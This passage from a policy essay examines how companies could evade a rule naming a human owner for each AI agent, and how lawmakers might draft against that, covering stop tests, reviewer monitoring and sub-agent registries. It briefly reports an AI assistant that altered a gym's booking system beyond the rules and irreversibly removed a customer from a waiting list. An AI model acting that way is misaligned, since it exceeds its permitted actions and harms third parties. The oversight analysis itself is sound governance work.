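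British banks also have supervisors who can question a manager before anything goes wrong, while the retailer has none. If the PRA is right that the regime works mainly through supervision, a register of owners at a lightly regulated company would lack the regime's most effective part, and the owners would hear from the authorities only after a failure.

People who have to answer for a system may ask for more control over it, assurances from others, or both. Abarca had considerable control and still relied on a letter, and American executives collect sub-certifications. A senior manager at the bank would probably keep the right to shut down the refund agent and ask the night-shift reviewer to sign a weekly statement that it was working properly.

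## How a named-owner rule could be evaded, and how to draft against it

The effect of a named-owner rule for AI agents would depend heavily on its wording. Lawmakers can borrow from several existing texts, but most are advisory, and the main one that is law does not apply yet.

### What current texts require

The EU's AI Act is a law that regulates "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It puts duties on both the company that supplies a system (the provider) and the organization that uses it (the deployer). A retailer's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

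*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the text as amended in July 2026, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to stop it safely with a stop button or similar control.

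Article 14 mainly covers the ability to override, while the deployer grants the right to do so. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. A deployer must also suspend a system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a serious enough risk.

Article 26 requires more than a name on a register, but it doesn't define how much authority is enough, set a minimum rank or require a single owner for each system. It also leaves the deployer free to organize its own resources. Its duties fall on the deployer, so it doesn't make the overseer personally answerable, though the overseer could still take some of the blame. The IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer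 followed the provider's instructions.

Companies have time to prepare. The law firm Cooley reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, took effect on July 27, 2026. The high-risk duties will now apply from December 2, 2027, for standalone systems and from August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report (2026). The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

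*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by the ministry MDDI, describes the framework as guidance and emphasizes that humans are ultimately accountable. Yet version 1.5 of the framework, from May 2026, lets a deployer tie an agent's identity to a department or a supervising agent instead of a person. IMDA is stricter about records, recommending that every agent have its own verifiable identity and that a central system issue and track these identities. It also recommends that people generally not give an agent permissions they lack themselves.

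Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published joint advice the same month. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends defining "legal accountability and risk ownership" in company policies and clearly assigning responsibility for errors, but it does not require that the responsible party be an individual. The agencies also want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. For now, they would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. CISA, one of the two American agencies, describes the contents as recommendations.

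Some binding rules make named individuals responsible, but for areas broader than a single agent. The British senior managers regime is law, while Australia's Defence policy on Accountable Officers is a department's internal policy. In the United States, Baker McKenzie found few laws that mention AI agents and describes none that requires a company to name a person for each agent. Other countries may have such a rule.

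Neely (2026) reports in *AI agents* that Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, has asked for evidence to help it write guidance and a statutory code on agentic AI. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, urges Australian boards to name an accountable owner for every agent without waiting for new rules.

### A junior owner

A lawmaker who took that advice might write, "Every deployed agent shall have a named human owner." This looks stricter than Singapore's framework because it rules out departments and supervising agents as owners. But the retailer could comply just by entering the night-shift reviewer's name in a spreadsheet.

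This would be an agency strategy, and the obvious answer is to require a minimum rank. It would be better to define that rank by powers than by job title, since the retailer could promote the reviewer to "vice president of refunds" without changing anything else. The rule might require an owner who can stop the agent without asking anyone, can spend $100,000 a year on its controls, and reports directly to a member of the executive committee. The evidence from finance is also strongest for senior owners. The drawback is that few people in a company have these powers, and those who do may know little about the software.

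A company can also exaggerate an owner's powers on paper, so the rule should require proof that the owner can stop the agent. Before launch and twice a year afterward, someone independent could phone the owner without warning, on a Saturday night for example, and ask them to stop it. An owner who had to wait until Monday for an engineer would fail the test. In the original example, the refund agent wrongly refused 3,000 claims in a weekend, or about 63 an hour if they were evenly spread. At that rate, an owner who stopped it within 20 minutes of the first error would have limited the damage to about 21 claims.

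The test should include reversing some of the agent's actions, because stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. In a test, the refund agent's owner might have to reopen 50 refused claims and get the customers paid. These tests would interrupt the service, and every extra person who can shut an agent down has credentials that someone could steal.

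If the owner failed the test, the rule could make the executive who approved the agent its owner until someone else passed. The executive who approved the refund agent would then have a selfish reason to give the product manager real power.

Even an owner who can stop the agent may need money to prevent the next failure. The rule could require a record of every request the owner makes for staff, tools or access, and require anyone who refuses a request to sign the refusal and give a reason. Internal auditors should keep this record, since the owner and the sponsor both have an interest in what it contains.

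Owners could abuse the record by requesting everything they can think of. An owner who had filed 60 requests could say after almost any failure that the company had been warned. Requiring an estimate of each request's cost and the harm it would prevent should discourage this, but would add paperwork. It is harder to deal with a sponsor who tells the product manager over lunch not to ask for anything this year, because that conversation leaves no record.

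### One owner for thousands of agents

The retailer could name one suitably powerful executive as the owner of all its agents. If it had 4,000 agents, an executive who worked 1,800 hours a year and did nothing else could spend 27 minutes a year on each.

With a limit of 40 agents per owner, the retailer would need 100 owners. If each spent a fifth of their time overseeing their agents, every agent would get nine hours of attention a year. At $150 an hour, that would cost $1,350 per agent. This is cheap for an agent that handles refunds, but it could exceed the value of an agent that books meeting rooms.

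A simple count is also easy to evade. The retailer could combine 50 agents into one that does 50 jobs, which would be no easier to supervise. Weighting each agent by the harm it could do would work better. IMDA describes a company, Dayos, that does something similar with support tickets. Its agent handles the 60 percent that are minor and fully reversible, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not touch the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

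A rule could similarly assign one point to an agent whose mistakes are small and easy to reverse and 20 points to an agent like the refund agent, and limit each owner to 40 points. The retailer would then have a reason to classify its refund agent as low-risk, and a regulator would have to check at least some of these classifications. The limit of 40 is only an illustration and isn't based on evidence.

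### Owners outside the firm, and committees

The clause does not say whom the owner must work for, so the retailer could name the vendor's account manager. The account manager may understand the agent better than anyone at the retailer but cannot change the returns policy, and under its contract the vendor cannot suspend the service unless the retailer asks. A better clause would require the owner to work for the deployer.

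The retailer's own employee may then lack the information to explain what the agent did. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organization that has to explain an automated decision often doesn't hold the evidence it needs. The EU's rules leave room for this because they require deployers of high-risk systems to keep only the logs under their control, for at least six months. A company that leaves its logs with the vendor therefore has to keep fewer of them.

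A named-owner rule could close this gap by requiring the deployer to secure access to the logs before launch. IMDA advises deployers that cannot get such features to consider another product or restrict what the agent does. The drug company MSD, for example, by default allows agents that come with outside software to work only within that software. The requirement would leave deployers with fewer products to choose from, especially retailers with little bargaining power.

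The retailer could also avoid having a real owner by using a committee. The clause requires a person, but the retailer could name the committee's chair, who would say after a failure that the members had decided together. Hood calls this herding. The rule should let the owner stop the agent without the committee's agreement. The committee could still give advice and add conditions before a launch.

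One owner cannot keep watch alone, however, because someone who works 40 hours a week is off duty for the other 128. The owner therefore needs deputies on every shift who can each stop the agent, while only the owner can restart it. This would lead to more mistaken stops. Giving deputies this power is compatible with requiring two people to agree before a risky action, as Article 14 does for some biometric identification, because that requirement does not make the agent harder to stop.

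The rule should also cover what happens when an agent's supervisors can't be reached. IMDA recommends denying the agent's actions by default in that case. For the refund agent, blocking payments while letting refusals continue would hurt customers, so the default should be to hold doubtful claims until a person can decide them.

### An agent by another name

The retailer could also avoid the rule by calling its agent a "refund assistant" or a "claims tool". This presentational strategy might work because "agent" has no settled definition. IMDA notes that one agent can use another as a tool, so a system could be both an agent and a tool.

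A technical definition of an agent does not prevent evasion. Reid and colleagues define an agent by a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result and repeats. That definition is sensible in a technical study, but if a law used it, a company could try to escape the law by having an employee click "continue" after each step.

A safer rule would define the systems it covers by what they can do. It could apply to any automated system that can pay or withhold money, change important records or end a service without a person genuinely deciding each case. This would have covered even Robodebt. It would also cover much ordinary payroll and billing software, so lawmakers would need to set a minimum level of possible harm above which the rule applies.

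Systems that only give advice, as UnitedHealth says nH Predict did, are harder for the rule to cover. It could require an owner for any system whose recommendations staff follow in, say, at least 95 percent of cases. A high rate would be a reason to register the system but not a sign of wrongdoing, because people rarely overrule a very good system. A company might respond by having staff reverse a few unimportant recommendations to stay below the threshold.

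### Agents that create other agents

An agent can start other agents without anyone at the company adding them to the register. If the refund agent started five sub-agents, each of those started five more, and each of those started another five, there would be 155 new agents and still only one entry in the register.

IMDA allows a sub-agent to be tied to a supervising agent, which is harmless if the chain ends with a person. The rule should therefore make the person who owns an agent answerable for every agent it starts, directly or indirectly. Counting all 155 agents toward the owner's limit would make sub-agents almost unusable, so the limit should depend on what the whole group can do.

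The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend technical controls that would make this practical. Agents should not delegate work without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. The company should regularly compare its registry with the agents that are running and deny access to any not listed. Agents should not be able to override these controls. An explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, similarly calls for systems to have, where appropriate, built-in constraints that they cannot override.

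Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in one of IMDA's case studies, links its payroll agent's authority to a person. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent may use and the most it may pay in total. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits and records the attempt. An investigator could trace a payment back to the director, but the trace would not show how carefully the director chose the limits.

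These controls will sometimes interrupt useful work, and they are most effective inside one company. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organization governs, systems in which several organizations share rules, and open environments with no central authority. Companies that share rules can agree to tell one another who owns their agents. On the open internet, the retailer's agent may deal with an agent whose owner nobody can identify, and then the owner of the retailer's agent can only end the exchange.

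Knowing the owner also does not settle who was at fault. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, each of which is a different place to look for responsibility. A badly worded returns policy would be a failure of specification. If nobody checked the refusals until Monday, that would be a failure of inspection.

### Approval by reflex

A powerful owner with a manageable number of agents can still approve whatever the agents propose, and so can the reviewers who work for that owner. To detect this, IMDA suggests monitoring the override rate, which is how often people reject or modify an agent's actions, and the response time. A low override rate may mean that people are approving without thinking, and a short response time may be a sign of fatigue or automation bias. IMDA presents no test of how well these measures work.

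The override rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent is wrong. Suppose a reviewer sees 300 recommendations a day and overrides three. If an independent check finds that 5 percent of the recommendations are wrong, the reviewer is missing at least 12 of about 15 errors a day. If only 1 percent are wrong, the reviewer may be catching every error, or may be rejecting three good recommendations and missing all three bad ones.

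The retailer should also compare each reviewer's response times for easy and difficult claims instead of looking at the average. A good reviewer may approve a simple $20 refund in five seconds, but it is more worrying if the same reviewer spends only five seconds on a disputed $1,000 claim.

Both figures are easy to manipulate once people know that someone is monitoring them. If the product manager sets a target of 3 percent, the reviewer can meet it by changing nine harmless decisions a day. Since IMDA's measure includes modifications, correcting the greeting in the agent's message might count. A reviewer can produce a respectable response time by leaving a claim open while doing something else. The retailer could also leave some obvious errors in the agent's work so that its reviewers appear alert.

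IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. This could identify a reviewer who approves everything. But if nearly everyone on the team does that, the outlier will be the one person who reads the claims, and a manager might treat that person as the problem.

Planting known errors is harder to game because it measures whether reviewers catch mistakes. An independent team should choose the errors from the agent's real past mistakes, count false alarms as well, and make sure no customer is affected. A reviewer who catches 24 of 30 planted errors scores 80 percent, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63 to 90 percent. It would take several months of results to tell a good reviewer from a mediocre one. The organization should therefore ask about a low-scoring reviewer's workload and information before considering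 a penalty.

Reviewers also need to know that a reasonable mistake will not hurt them. The rule could forbid employers to discipline people, or cut their pay, for overriding or pausing an agent in good faith. To qualify for this protection, a reviewer might have to record a reason at the time, such as "40 refusals in ten minutes, normally five". The protection would reduce the blame for a mistaken override, so reviewers would need less certainty before acting. IMDA suggests that companies can require a written justification before a person either approves or rejects a high-risk action, which would avoid making approval the easier option.

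This protection would cover some careless overrides as well as sensible ones. It should not extend to a reviewer who repeatedly stops the agent without evidence. It can't prevent a manager from giving a reviewer worse shifts six months later and citing another reason.

### Keeping the firm liable

A company may try to shift its liability onto the named owner. The retailer could tell its customers that the product manager was in charge, or have the manager sign a contract to repay the company for any losses. The rule should state that naming an owner does not reduce the company's liability, and should void such contracts except where the owner was dishonest.

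This would fit the direction of existing law. California's AB 316 bars the defense that an AI system acted autonomously. *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) reports that Britain's regulator holds companies responsible for protecting personal data even when their AI systems act autonomously. But *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that important gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. Keeping the retailer liable would not by itself make the developer pay for a faulty model.

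Keeping the firm liable has a drawback for supporters of named owners, because the owner has less to lose if the firm pays for everything. The owner could still lose their job and reputation, and a regulator could fine an owner who ignored obvious precautions. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the firm may pay that fine. Allowing it would make the job easier to fill but weaken the owner's incentive to take care.

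### The remedies compared

The evidence for these remedies comes from other settings, such as banks, courts and experiments with managers. In the table, "indirect evidence" means that research in those settings supports the idea behind a remedy. "Inference" means that the remedy is based on reasoning, even if official guidance recommends something similar.

| Evasion | Drafting remedy | Main cost | Remaining weakness | Support |
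|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior owner | Minimum seniority, defined by powers | Few eligible people, who may know little about the software | Powers that exist only on paper | Indirect evidence from finance |
| Owner without real power | Unannounced tests of stopping and reversing the agent | Interrupted service and more credentials to protect | Owner may pass the test but not notice a real failure | Inference |
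| Owner denied resources | Signed record of refused requests | Paperwork and defensive requests | Informal pressure not to ask | Inference |
| One owner for thousands of agents | Limit weighted by possible harm | More owners to pay | Company may understate the risk | Inference |
| Vendor's employee as owner | Owner works for the deployer, which secures access to logs | Smaller choice of vendors | Large vendors may refuse | Inference |
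| Committee | Owner and deputies can each stop the agent alone | More mistaken stops | Pressure from colleagues | Inference |
| Agent relabeled as a tool | Definition based on what the system can do | Covers some ordinary software | Disputes over systems that only advise | Inference |
| Agent that creates others | Owner answers for all of them; expiry times and a checked registry | Interrupted work | Agents that belong to other companies | Inference |
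| Approval by reflex | Override rates and response times, checked with planted errors | Staff time and independent checking | Reviewers and managers can game the figures | Inference |
| Fear of overriding | Protection for good-faith overrides | Protects some careless overrides | Disguised retaliation | Indirect evidence from courts and experiments |
| Owner blamed in place of the firm | Firm remains liable | Weaker personal incentive | Small fines and underfunded subsidiaries | Inference |

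### A longer clause

With the main remedies added, the clause might read:

> The deployer shall name one of its own employees as the owner of each automated system that can pay or withhold money, change important records or end a service without a person genuinely deciding each case. The owner and each listed deputy shall be able to stop the system acting alone. The owner shall control a budget for the system's safeguards and answer for every agent the system starts. No owner shall exceed the permitted workload. Anyone who refuses an owner's request for resources shall sign the refusal. No employer shall penalize a person for stopping or overriding the system in good faith. Naming an owner does not reduce the deployer's liability.

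The details, such as the workload limit and the stop tests, could go in regulations that are easier to change as agents improve. Lawmakers should probably apply the full rule only where an agent could do substantial harm. That would include the refund agent, which caused $120,000 of harm in one weekend, but usually not an agent that summarizes meetings. A small bakery with one ordering agent could easily follow most of the rule, because the baker already has the power to switch the agent off and is responsible for what it does.

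The longer clause would still need enforcement. A regulator could not inspect every agent, but it could pick ten owners from the register at random and ask each to stop their agent, show the last request the company refused, and explain the last time they overruled the agent. An owner who needed someone else's help with all three would be an owner in name only, and the penalty should fall on the company that appointed them.
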